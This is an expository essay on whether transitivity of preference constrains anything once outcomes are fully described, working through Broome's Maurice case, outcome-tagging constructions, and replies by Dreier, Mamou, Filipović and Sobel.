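# Transitivity of preference when outcomes are fully described

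## Preferences, cycles and full states

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, ought to choose given what it wants and believes. Nearly every version of the theory requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. If the agent instead prefers C to A, its preferences are cyclic, and most decision theorists regard cyclic preferences as irrational.

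Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives an example set in 1955. An academic can have one of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the rank is higher and the pay only slightly lower. But she prefers C to A, because the gap in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

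The academic may be irrational, or the letters A, B and C may describe her options badly. Suppose she would find it humiliating to become an assistant professor after turning down an associate professorship, but would not mind the junior title if the alternative had been a full professorship on much lower pay. Then C covers two different outcomes, and she ranks four outcomes without a cycle. From best to worst, they are the assistant post taken over the full professorship, the full professorship, the associate professorship, and the assistant post taken over the associate professorship. If every cycle can be redescribed in this way, transitivity may rule out very little.

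### Completeness, transitivity and acyclicity

Write X ≿ Y when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. This is weak preference, and it yields the other two relations. The agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y, when X ≿ Y holds and Y ≿ X does not. It is indifferent between them, written X ~ Y, when both hold. Three conditions on these relations matter for what follows:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X, or both.
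- Transitivity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ … ≻ Xₙ closes into a circle with Xₙ ≻ X₁.

Many textbooks state transitivity for weak preference instead: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. This version is stronger because it implies the condition in the list and also makes indifference transitive.

How plausible completeness is depends on what a preference is. Many economists identify preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. On that view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, completeness holds automatically as long as the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better or more desirable than another, which explains the choice but is distinct from it. On this view, a person can fail to rank two careers without judging them equally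 good. The judgement view also allows preferences between things that nobody could offer the agent as a pair.

Transitivity implies acyclicity. If X₁ ≻ X₂ and X₂ ≻ X₃, transitivity gives X₁ ≻ X₃, and repeating the step along the chain gives X₁ ≻ Xₙ, which rules out Xₙ ≻ X₁. Acyclicity does not imply transitivity, as an adaptation of a second example of Gustafsson's shows. In his example, someone is choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. She cannot taste a difference of one lump, and when she cannot taste a difference she prefers less sugar, for her health. So she prefers one lump to two and two to three. But she can taste a difference of two lumps, and because she has a sweet tooth she prefers three lumps to one, which completes a cycle. If her sweet tooth were weaker, the extra pleasure of three lumps might exactly balance her worry about sugar, so that she was indifferent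 between three lumps and one. She would still prefer one to two and two to three. Her preferences would then be acyclic but not transitive, because transitivity would require her to prefer one lump to three.

A drinker who has the sweet tooth but no worry about sugar violates only the textbook version of transitivity. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. This is her only strict preference, and violating the condition on strict preference takes more than one.

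An argument against cyclic preferences therefore does not establish transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, raises this objection to the best-known argument against cycles, the money pump. In a money pump, an agent pays for a series of trades and ends up with something it could have kept for free. Even if this argument succeeds, it does not apply to the coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump and three. Mongin thinks the most interesting attempt to extend it to her is an earlier one by Gustafsson, who replaced the three options with three lotteries over them.

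Even acyclicity has weaker and stronger versions. Gustafsson begins with Three-Step Acyclicity, which excludes only cycles of three options. An agent with the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D ≻ A still satisfies it if they are indifferent between A and C and between B and D, because any three of the four options then include one of those pairs.

### Numbers and best options

For a finite set of options, weak preference is complete and transitive, in the textbook sense, if and only if we can give each option X a number u(X) such that X ≿ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y).

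One direction is immediate, because "at least as great as" is itself complete and transitive on the real numbers. For the other direction, let u(X) be the number of options Z in the set for which X ≿ Z, counting X itself. If X ≿ Y, then by transitivity X also ranks at least as high as everything that Y does, so X's count is at least as large as Y's. If X ≿ Y fails, completeness gives Y ≻ X. Y's count then includes everything in X's count and also Y itself, which X's count does not include, so Y's count is larger. Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and −7. Infinite sets need further conditions.

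Numbers cannot represent the academic's cycle of preferences, because that would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). The coffee drinker who is indifferent between one lump and three is an intermediate case. Assigning 3, 2 and 1 to one, two and three lumps respects both of her strict preferences, but it wrongly ranks one lump above three, as does any other assignment that respects them. On a finite set, numbers can be assigned so that the strictly preferred option always has the larger number if and only if strict preferences are acyclic, though a difference in number need not reflect a preference.

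Acyclicity also guarantees that a finite menu has a best option, in the modest sense that the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it. If there were no such option, the agent could start at any option and keep moving to one she prefers. Because the menu is finite, she would eventually return to an option she had already left, completing a cycle. Conversely, a menu whose options form a single cycle has no best option. Gustafsson's Maximization Rule permits an agent to choose an option only if she prefers no available alternative to it. The rule therefore permits none of the three contracts, because for each one there is another that the academic prefers.

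She could instead use the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Gustafsson also considers. It excludes an option X only when there is an available Y that the agent prefers both to X and to everything she ranks below X. The rule permits all three contracts. For instance, she prefers the full professorship to the associate professorship, but she doesn't prefer it to the assistant professorship, which she ranks below the associate professorship. The rule would still exclude a full professorship that paid a dollar less than A. An agent with cyclic preferences can therefore choose, and can avoid some plainly bad choices, but she cannot pick something that she ranks at least as high as everything else on offer.

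### Three ways to describe a trip to Rome

All of this holds whatever the letters stand for. But whether a particular agent breaks the rules depends on what each option's description includes, and people do not all mean the same thing by describing outcomes "in full". A coarse description, such as "a trip to Rome", leaves out what the trip cost and what else the traveller could have done.

Gustafsson uses the term "final outcome" for a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage used "consequence" for a similar purpose, to mean anything that may happen to the person. He used "state" for a way the world might be that the agent does not control, such as rain in Rome. An act and a state together determine a consequence. Here, "full state" means a final outcome in Gustafsson's sense. Its length depends on what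 the agent cares about. For a traveller who cares about ancient ruins, money and courage, a full state might be "a week among the ruins, 900 euros poorer, having turned down a climbing trip out of fear". For a traveller who cares only about ruins and money, the description would leave out the climbing trip.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the doctrine that outcomes may include only local features "localism". In the most extreme version, the only such feature is the amount of money the agent receives. Milder versions add social status or overall well-being, but all versions exclude the act that produced the outcome and the alternatives that were available. A localist can record the week in Rome and the bank balance but not the alternative of a climbing trip, so a localist outcome is not a full state for a traveller who spends the whole week thinking only about that trip.

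A second kind of description gives a momentary state, which covers everything at one moment. For example, the traveller is in Rome, in a hotel by the river, with 2,000 euros in the bank. An agent can leave a momentary state and come back to it. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist uses such states and stipulates that they contain everything the agent cares about, so the agent has no further preferences about the route it took or when it arrived. Under that stipulation, a momentary state is also a full state, and it can recur.

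A full state recurs only if everything in it goes back to how it was. If a traveller cares about money and spends 200 euros on going home and returning to Rome, then Rome with 2,000 euros and Rome with 1,800 euros are different states. Including the date in the description also prevents a state from recurring, since noon on 1 June 2030 comes only once.

The most inclusive description is a history, a complete course of events, which philosophers often call a possible world. The traveller's history includes her childhood, the week in Rome, the flight home, every later visit and whatever happens after her death. fbacus, a commenter on nostalgebraist's post, holds that histories are the proper objects of preference and that anything coarser is a useful approximation. fbacus grants that nobody cares about the location of every particle in 10,000 BC, but this only means that agents are indifferent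 between many histories. A theorist may group these as one outcome, so that "a trip to Rome" becomes a very large set of histories. A single history cannot recur. If the traveller goes to Rome forty times, one history contains all forty visits.

Gustafsson's definition alone does not settle whether a full state can recur. If an agent cares only about its present circumstances, a description of everything it cares about may be true again next year. If it also cares how it reached those circumstances, its second arrival in Rome is a different full state from its first. The issue does not arise in Gustafsson's examples, where final outcomes are at the ends of a decision tree and the agent has no further choices.

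Returning repeatedly to the same states is easy to confuse with having cyclic preferences. Another commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* gives the case of someone who wants to tour three American cities for ever, flying from Chicago to New York, then to San Francisco, then back to Chicago. The commenter writes that this may be silly and wasteful, but it isn't illogical. The momentary states recur, yet the traveller prefers one history, the endless tour, to the others. fbacus takes the same view of an agent who happily goes round such a circuit for ever, even one who pays for every lap.

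### A suspicion that the ban is empty

nostalgebraist does not set out to defend cyclic preferences, which the post describes as "kind of silly", but suspects that "injunctions against them are more vacuous than they initially appear". The reasoning starts from states that contain everything the agent cares about. Suppose the agent can go from A to B to C and back to A. When it returns, nothing it cares about has changed, and this is as true after ten thousand laps as after one. By the agent's own preferences, then, going round cannot have been bad. Now suppose that each step costs a dollar and that the agent cares about money. In that case the agent never gets back to A. It gets to A with three dollars less, which is a different state, and the original circle of three was a misdescription. Any harm comes from a fact about the world, namely that spent money does not reappear, and an agent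 capable of planning can take that fact into account.

The argument is a good response to the idea that going round in a circle is bad in itself. It is a weaker response to the objection that a cycle leaves no best option, because that objection applies even if the agent never moves between states. nostalgebraist partly concedes this in a footnote, writing that a cycle gives no overall ranking of states, so it is unclear what an agent with cyclic preferences should plan to achieve, and that this may be the real reason to avoid such preferences.

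Switching to histories does not obviously help. When fbacus proposed it, nostalgebraist answered that rationality then requires very little. Someone's preferences could look nonsensical from one moment to the next, and this would not show up in the theory, because labels such as "A" hide the individual moments. That leaves only a set with a relation on it and an argument about whether the relation ought to be transitive.

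fbacus replied with an example about shirts. Someone who likes green shirts at weekends and red ones on weekdays, and pays a dollar to swap every Saturday and Monday, has perfectly orderly preferences over histories. But suppose that for next Monday, with the rest of history held fixed, the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow and red to green. This is a real cycle, and its members are histories, or large sets of them, none of which can happen twice. So a ban on cycles does exclude something even when the descriptions run from the beginning of the world to its end.

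The example depends on fbacus's assumption that the choices made along the way make no difference to how much the wearer likes the result. If the wearer regards wearing red after turning down green as different from wearing red after turning down yellow, then "red" covers two outcomes and the preferences no longer form a cycle, as with the academic and her contracts. Gustafsson, who defends acyclicity as a requirement of rationality, accepts the general point. He writes that without some restriction on how finely one may divide outcomes, the requirement would be compatible with any sequence of choices, because a finer division would remove every alleged violation.

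## How a finer description removes a cycle

The best-known cycle of this kind is that of Maurice, a character John Broome introduced in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice can stay at home, visit Rome or go mountaineering. As Filipović recounts in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024), he prefers home to Rome because visiting cities bores him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone up a mountain. He doesn't mind turning down mountaineering for Rome, because he regards that choice as cultured. With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H.

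Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a second example and attributes it to the economist Amartya Sen, though it is also attributed to the philosopher Philip Pettit. A guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and the host keeps the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one.

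Neither Maurice nor the guest seems confused. Each has a consideration, cowardice or politeness, that applies to only one of the three pairs. Filipović points out that more examples are easy to build, because the agent needs only two or more concerns that conflict in some pairs and not in others.

### Splitting one option in two

"Staying at home" covers two situations. Write H(R) for staying at home having refused Rome, and H(M) for staying at home having refused mountaineering. In the choice between home and Rome, staying at home means refusing Rome, so what Maurice prefers to Rome is H(R). His preference for Rome over mountaineering does not involve home and stays as it was. In the choice between home and mountaineering, staying at home means refusing mountaineering, so he prefers mountaineering to H(M). Together, the three preferences are:

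H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M)

This is a ranking of four outcomes, which the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent. It is no longer a cycle because the last outcome is not the same as the first.

The guest's cycle disappears in the same way. The guest ranks the big apple with the orange left for the host first, then the orange, then the small apple, and last the big apple with the small one left for the host. Here the finer description only has to record who eats what, without mentioning a refusal, because the host eats whatever the guest leaves.

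We could also break Maurice's cycle by splitting mountaineering instead of home, which gives M(H) ≻ H ≻ R ≻ M(R), or by splitting Rome, which gives R(M) ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R(H). Both fit his choices as well as splitting home does, so we need to know his reasons to decide which option to split. Mamou describes a counterpart, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so Rome is the option to split in her case.

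Maurice can still have an attitude to staying at home in general. Mamou applies Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory to the example. In that theory, the desirability of a coarse outcome is the average of the desirabilities of its finer versions, weighted by their probabilities:

Des(home) = Des(home, Rome refused) × P(Rome refused) + Des(home, mountains refused) × P(mountains refused)

Suppose Maurice assigns a desirability of 4 to staying home when the alternative is Rome, 3 to Rome, 2 to mountaineering, and 1 to staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. Before he hears what the alternative is, he thinks the two versions of home are equally likely if he stays. Home is then worth 2.5 to him, which is less than Rome and more than mountaineering. If he learns that the alternative is Rome, home is worth 4 and he stays, but if he learns that it is mountaineering, home is worth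 1 and he goes. His choices look cyclic if we treat both versions of home as the same outcome, but they all follow from one ranking of the four outcomes and a change in what he knows.

How much splitting an outcome weakens transitivity depends on how we split it. Filipović divides home by the feature that Maurice cares about, into staying at home and being a coward, and staying at home and not being a coward. Transitivity still rules out some preferences under this division. Suppose Maurice can also visit Paris, and that refusing Paris, like refusing Rome, is not cowardly. Staying at home without being a coward is then the same outcome whether the alternative is Rome or Paris. If he prefers Paris to home and home to Rome, transitivity requires him to prefer Paris to Rome. Mamou instead divides home by the option Maurice refused. Staying at home having refused Rome and staying at home having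 refused Paris are then different outcomes, so his preferences about home no longer commit him to any preference between Paris and Rome.

### Tagging every option

Including the refused option in the description of each outcome removes any cycle, however bad the reasons behind it. Filipović's example is Herb, an investor whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Nothing he knows about the companies explains these preferences. He just hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault. But if we split Fiat according to the alternative, Herb, like Maurice, has a ranking without a cycle, with "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" at the top and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

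We can remove any cycle of pairwise choices by describing each option together with the pair that contains it. "Home" becomes "home, from the pair home and Rome" or "home, from the pair home and mountaineering". Three options form three pairs and therefore give six of these tagged outcomes, each available in exactly one choice. We then assign 1 to the tagged outcome that the agent takes from each pair and 0 to the one it refuses, or 1 to both if it is indifferent. Whatever the agent does, it never takes an outcome with a lower number than the one it refuses. Ranking the outcomes by these numbers gives a complete and transitive ordering that reproduces the agent's behaviour.

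For Maurice, the three outcomes with the number 1 are home when the alternative is Rome, Rome when the alternative is mountaineering, and mountaineering when the alternative is home. The recipe would work just as well for someone who settled each pair by tossing a coin. Transitivity applies only when an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, with the same Y in both preferences. Each tagged outcome is available in only one choice, so no two choices can have a Y in common.

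With larger menus, each option is tagged with the whole menu it appears on. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, discuss another of Sen's examples, in which someone at a dinner table can take an apple or nothing. She takes an apple if the basket holds two, but nothing if it holds only one, because taking the last one would be bad manners. Her choices violate a standard condition, that an option she picks from a large menu should still be her pick from any smaller menu that contains it, though they don't form a cycle. Tagging removes this violation too, because we can assign 1 to whatever she takes from each menu and 0 to everything else on it. The apple then gets 0 when it is the last one and 1 when there is another.

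Sen (1993) concluded in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms. The tags support this conclusion, since the choices alone do not distinguish Maurice from Herb. In *Choosing and Describing*, Neumann (2007) responds to Sen's example of a person who always takes the second-largest piece of cake. Neumann argues that the description of each piece should include every identifying feature relevant to the decision, and that Sen's inconsistencies then disappear. Neumann says this leaves a less aggressive notion of consistency.

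In another of Sen's cases, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would stay at home if the acquaintance were offering cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura split "tea" into two outcomes, tea in a house where people take cocaine and tea in a house that is presumably free of it. The person may rank staying at home between the two. This description needs no tag, because the person cares about the house and the menu matters only as evidence about it.

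Bossert and Suzumura handle the last apple differently. They leave the options coarse and add a norm that lists the forbidden options on each menu. The agent's choice must be at least as good as everything the norm permits. An agent's choices can still violate their theory, because it takes the norm as given. If we could write the norm after seeing the choices, we could forbid everything the agent did not take, and any behaviour would then fit complete indifference, which is a transitive preference.

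### Counting the excluded patterns

Counting preference patterns gives a sense of how much the tags weaken transitivity. Suppose an agent strictly prefers one member of every pair. Among n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each preference can go either way, so there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns. The transitive patterns are the rankings of the n options, and there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 of them.

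| Coarse options | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Transitive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three options, only two of the eight possible patterns of preference violate transitivity, one for each direction round the circle. With ten options there are about 35 trillion patterns, and a person who tossed a coin for every pair would have about one chance in ten million of satisfying transitivity. The requirement is therefore very demanding when outcomes are described coarsely, but all 35 trillion patterns satisfy it if each outcome is tagged with the pair it was offered in.

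The difference grows when menus can contain more than two options. Three options form four menus of two or more, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways to pick one option from each menu. Only 6 of these follow a ranking of the options. With four options, only 24 of the 20,736 ways follow a ranking. If each option's description includes the menu it is offered in, all of these ways again fit a ranking of the options as described.

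The tags also stop the theory from predicting choices. If someone's preferences over ten coarse options are transitive, nine observations can be enough to work out all 45 preferences. Once we know that she prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third and so on down to the tenth, the other 36 follow. With tags, even if we watched her choose from 44 of the pairs, we couldn't use transitivity to predict her choice from the last.

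### Why full descriptions already contain the tags

If outcomes are histories, nobody has to add the tags, because each history already includes what Maurice was offered and refused. Staying at home after refusing Rome and staying at home after refusing mountaineering are therefore different histories, even if Maurice never thinks about cowardice.

Histories also include dates, so they can accommodate behaviour that menu tags cannot. Someone who strictly prefers home to Rome in May and Rome to home in June has reversed a preference between the same two tagged outcomes, but the histories differ because the dates do. A history may also contain many choices, and a theorist can fit an agent's whole policy by assigning utility 1 to every history in which the agent follows that policy throughout and 0 to all others.

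*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) contains a related formal result. Its utilities depend both on what a decision leads to and on what the alternatives would have led to. Preferences over these combined descriptions are transitive, but the pairwise preferences they induce over the coarse outcomes can be intransitive, even when every menu has the same number of options.

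A full state contains a tag only if the agent cares about it. What Maurice refused belongs in his full states because he minds being a coward. If he did not care what he had refused, the two versions of home would be the same full state, and his cycle would remain. Filipović thinks that few agents with cyclic preferences are this indifferent. An agent with cyclic preferences values an option more against one rival than against another, usually for some reason. If the description can include anything the agent treats as a reason, then including the reason for the cycle removes the cycle. Herb cares a great deal whether the alternative to his Fiat shares is Volkswagen, so this standard removes even his cycle.

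A finer description does not always remove a cycle. The shirt wearer in fbacus's example has cyclic preferences, and by assumption the choices that led to the result don't affect how much the wearer likes it. A finer description would add only details that the wearer is indifferent to.

### Broome's emptiness argument

Broome used Maurice's case against a view of rationality that takes its name from David Hume. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), he defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratch on one's little finger. An extreme Humean has nothing to add. A moderate Humean adds that some preferences are irrational in combination, and counts transitivity among the constraints. Mamou reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, which run roughly as follows:

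1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering are rational but not transitive.
3. Splitting home in two resolves the conflict, because his preferences over the finer outcomes are transitive.
4. But if every such split is acceptable, transitivity is an empty requirement, because a split can remove any violation.
5. There are two ways to prevent this. Rationality could forbid some of the splits, or it could require indifference between some of the outcomes that they produce.
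6. A moderate Humean must reject both, because each condemns a particular preference that is consistent with the agent's others.
7. Moderate Humeanism therefore collapses into extreme Humeanism.

Someone could reject the argument's second step by insisting on coarse outcomes and calling Maurice irrational. Transitivity would then constrain preferences as strongly as before, but the guest who politely took the small apple would be irrational too. Mamou instead objects to the sixth step, arguing that decision theory works with whatever description it is given and doesn't determine which ways of splitting outcomes are acceptable. Broome himself gives up Humeanism and accepts that rationality requires indifference in some cases.

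The tagging construction supports the fourth step, but it proves less than the word "empty" suggests. It shows that no set of choices can violate transitivity once every outcome has its tag, but leaves open whether attitudes can. Maurice's six tagged outcomes form fifteen pairs, and he could choose from only three of them. The other twelve are hypothetical comparisons, such as comparing home when the alternative was Rome with mountaineering when the alternative was home. If he also has preferences about these, his preferences may form a cycle.

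Broome accordingly limits his conclusion to practical preferences, which are those between things that a single choice could offer. A moderate Humean, he writes, must believe that "rationality allows a person to have any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever". For an economist who identifies preferences with choices, these are the only preferences, so transitivity over tagged outcomes rules nothing out. Those who take preferences to be judgements can ask Maurice about the other twelve pairs, and his answers may not match the ranking that the construction assigns to him. The construction gives the number 1 to everything he takes, so it makes him indifferent between staying at home having refused Rome and going up a mountain having refused to stay at home, but a man who is afraid of mountains probably isn't indifferent between them.

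## What transitivity still requires: comparisons no one can face

Maurice's finer ranking, H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M), contains four outcomes and therefore six pairs. His choices settle only three of them: home or Rome, Rome or mountaineering, and mountaineering or home. Transitivity settles the rest. He prefers H(R), staying at home having refused Rome, to R, and he prefers R to M, so transitivity requires him to prefer H(R) to M. By the same reasoning, he must prefer both R and H(R) to H(M).

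Nobody can offer Maurice any of these last three pairs. Suppose a friend tries to offer him H(R) and M by saying that he can stay at home or come up the mountain. If Maurice stays at home, he refuses the mountain, so he gets H(M), not H(R). Adding Rome to the offer doesn't help, because by staying at home he would then refuse both trips, which is a fifth outcome. H(R) and M are both possible, but no choice has exactly these two as its options.

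Maurice can still violate transitivity when the description of each outcome includes what he refused. Leaving indifference aside, his three hypothetical comparisons can go eight ways, and only one of these is transitive when combined with his choices. If he would rather be on the mountain than at home having refused Rome, his preferences form the cycle H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(R). He would make the same choices if his preferences were transitive.

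The philosopher James Dreier used this point in *Rational preference* (1996) to answer the emptiness argument in Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* Dreier hoped to read decision theory as a Humean account of practical rationality, so he needed constraints that never rule out a preference on its own, and transitivity over hypothetical comparisons is one. Maurice is free to mind or not mind having refused a mountain, but if he doesn't mind, he cannot rationally choose as he does.

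In a passage that Mamou quotes, Dreier would simply ask Maurice whether he prefers hiking to staying at home because he cares how hiking relates to that alternative. If Maurice had never noticed that his preferences were intransitive, or had noticed and didn't care, Dreier would count them as irrational. Lara Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* (2016) gives Dreier's general rule that outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually has a preference between them. Under this rule, if Maurice is indifferent between the two versions of staying at home, his preferences still form the original cycle.

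### Knowing what one would prefer

Dreier argues at length that people can have such preferences and can know them fairly reliably. As Filipović explains the view, a hypothetical comparison is an exercise in abstraction. Maurice imagines that staying at home would not be cowardly, and asks himself whether he would like it more than mountaineering. He is afraid of the mountains and would go only to avoid being a coward, so he would presumably rather stay at home. Filipović accepts that these preferences are legitimate and objects only to how Dreier uses them.

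The exercise seems less strange if we think of the objects of preference as items of news, a suggestion of Jeffrey's that Buchak describes. Maurice can ask whether he would be happier to learn that he will spend Saturday at home, having turned down Rome, or that he will spend it on a mountain. He can answer without being able to choose between the two outcomes. The desirabilities in Mamou's calculation, 4 for H(R) and 2 for M, presuppose an answer to this question.

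Filipović also points to a precedent in Savage's theory, where an act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state of the world. In Savage's example, a cook decides whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. Breaking it yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and no omelette if it is rotten. A constant act has the same outcome in every state, so one constant act, which no cook could perform, yields a six-egg omelette even if the sixth egg is rotten. Savage still needs preferences between constant acts because he uses them to define preferences between outcomes. Decision theorists therefore relied on hypothetical comparisons long before Dreier did, though someone who distrusts such comparisons could distrust Savage's theory for the same reason.

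Hypothetical comparisons make no sense if preferences are dispositions to choose. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) adopts a definition of this kind, common in economics, as a way of making progress. On this definition, a person prefers A to B if she would choose A when given a choice between them. Broome notes that it needs adjusting for indifference, since a person who is indifferent between two options still picks one. A harder problem for Dreier is that nobody could have a choice between H(R) and M, so the definition gives no meaning to a preference between them. Dreier's reply depends on taking preferences to be judgements instead.

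### Sobel's two kinds of preference

In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel (1997) keeps both ways of thinking about preference and separates them. A pairwise preference is what the agent would choose if offered two particular options. Sobel uses an example to argue that pairwise preferences can form a cycle even when they are rational. A preference "tout court" is a relation between the agent's actual valuations, and he argues that these preferences cannot form a cycle.

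Mamou's numbers for Maurice show how a person's pairwise preferences can differ from his actual valuations. Suppose Maurice can stay at home or go to Rome this weekend. Staying at home would not be cowardly, so he values it at 4. He values Rome at 3 and mountaineering, which he has not been offered, at 2. If he had instead been offered home or mountaineering, he would have valued home at only 1 and gone mountaineering. He therefore prefers mountaineering to home in a pairwise comparison, even though he actually values home more.

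Maurice's three pairwise preferences don't conflict with his actual valuations, because the preferences belong to three different situations, while the valuations all belong to one. This also makes Dreier's hypothetical comparison more familiar, since Maurice compares H(R) with M whenever he has an invitation to Rome, is about to decline it, and thinks about how much worse a weekend in the mountains would be.

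However, Sobel's conclusion is stronger than Dreier's. If a valuation is an amount, like a height, then valuations cannot form a cycle for the same reason that heights cannot. Nobody could then violate transitivity, so it would be a fact about valuations rather than a rule for rational people to follow. Dreier needs a rule that Maurice might break, so he needs preferences to be judgements that people can make about one pair at a time, without first deciding how much each outcome is worth. On that view, fbacus's shirt wearer, who ranks red, yellow and green shirts in a circle for the same Monday, could really have cyclic preferences. If Sobel is right, the wearer's cycle can't consist of valuations, so it must consist of pairwise preferences.

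### Mauricette and Alanis

Mamou argues that preferring H(R) to M is neither necessary nor sufficient for a chooser like Maurice to be rational. The counterexample to necessity is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice, but because Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. She loves skiing, and nothing in her story suggests that she would rather be at home than skiing, whatever else she had turned down. So she seems to fail Dreier's test, although her preferences look as reasonable as Maurice's.

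We can repair the test by dividing Rome instead of home, as Mauricette's reasons require. Maurice had to prefer H(R) to M because he preferred H(R) to R and R to M, with the same R in both preferences. Mauricette chooses home over R(H) and R(M) over mountaineering. Since R(H) and R(M) are different outcomes, transitivity doesn't require her to prefer H(R) to M.

Her ranking, R(M) ≻ M ≻ H ≻ R(H), instead commits her to preferring R(M) to H, M to R(H), and R(M) to R(H), and her reasons support all three. She likes Rome without homesickness best, then skiing, then staying at home, and a homesick trip to Rome least. Dreier's own rule also treats Rome as two outcomes and home as one, because she has a preference between the two trips but, as far as we know, none between the two ways of staying at home.

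Mamou's counterexample to sufficiency is Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that she prefers H(R) to M. She enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than she enjoys skiing. She passes the test that Mauricette failed, but Mamou says this preference isn't what makes sense of her choices, which still depend on how she feels about Rome when she could have stayed at home.

Mamou is right that one hypothetical preference cannot show that someone is rational. Alanis prefers staying at home having refused Rome, H(R), to mountaineering, M. If she also preferred staying at home having refused mountaineering, H(M), to H(R), her preferences would include the cycle M ≻ H(M) ≻ H(R) ≻ M. Transitivity is a condition on all of her preferences taken together.

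Mamou recognises that Dreier could amend the test to cover all of them, but thinks this would demand too much. Tagging every option with its alternative produces twelve hypothetical comparisons for three options and 3,960 for ten. Mamou also complains that the test shifts the burden of proof, because an experimenter could reject Maurice's description of his own options until Maurice backed it up with preferences about choices he can never face.

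The number of comparisons is a smaller problem than it seems, because a person can have consistent preferences without having checked every pair of them, just as with beliefs. Indifference also reduces the number. Maurice doesn't care what he turned down to go to Rome or the mountains, so four outcomes are enough to describe his attitudes, and only three hypothetical comparisons remain. Mamou also objects that the test doesn't explain which features of an option matter to an agent, or why, and this is harder to answer. We knew to divide Rome into separate outcomes for Mauricette only because we already knew about her homesickness. Mamou accepts that hypothetical preferences can be evidence that someone is rational, but wants a separate theory of how agents represent their options.

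### Adding the missing preferences

Filipović thinks the amended test would still be too easy to pass. Herb, the investor with cyclic preferences among car shares, plausibly also prefers "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" to both Volkswagen and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". With those preferences, he satisfies transitivity. But Filipović says they leave his choices among the shares as circular as before, and that Dreier hasn't explained why they should make Herb rational. We could add suitable preferences to any other circular pattern, so Filipović concludes the theory is too weak.

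He is right that transitivity rules out no pattern of choices, as the tagging construction showed. But it rules out many combinations of choices and attitudes. If we take Herb's three choices as given, tag every option with its alternative, and ignore indifference, his twelve hypothetical comparisons can go 2¹² = 4,096 ways. There are 720 rankings of six outcomes, and each of his three choices halves that number, leaving 90. So only 90 of the 4,096 possible sets of attitudes, about 2%, are transitive.

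A real investor also can't just add the preferences he needs. If preferences are judgements, Herb either makes these judgements or doesn't. They also fit poorly with his stated aim. Herb says he only wants a high return, and a Fiat share pays the same whichever company he rejected to buy it. If that is all he wants, he should be indifferent between the two versions of Fiat. They then count as one outcome, and his preferences are cyclic. To escape the cycle, he has to care about the rejected alternative for its own sake, so a high return can't be his only aim.

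If Herb admitted this, he would be consistent but very odd. Humeans can accept that, because they don't think odd desires are irrational. Someone who wants to call him irrational needs a further principle, such as a requirement to be indifferent between the two versions of Fiat.

Dreier also argues that the theory has some bearing on conduct. In a passage Filipović quotes, Dreier says that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and that whether those preferences are rational depends on the agent's other preferences. So if two people turn down the same evening at home and climb the same mountain, only one of them might be acting rationally. Filipović doubts that this gives the theory much practical significance if it also has to accept Herb.

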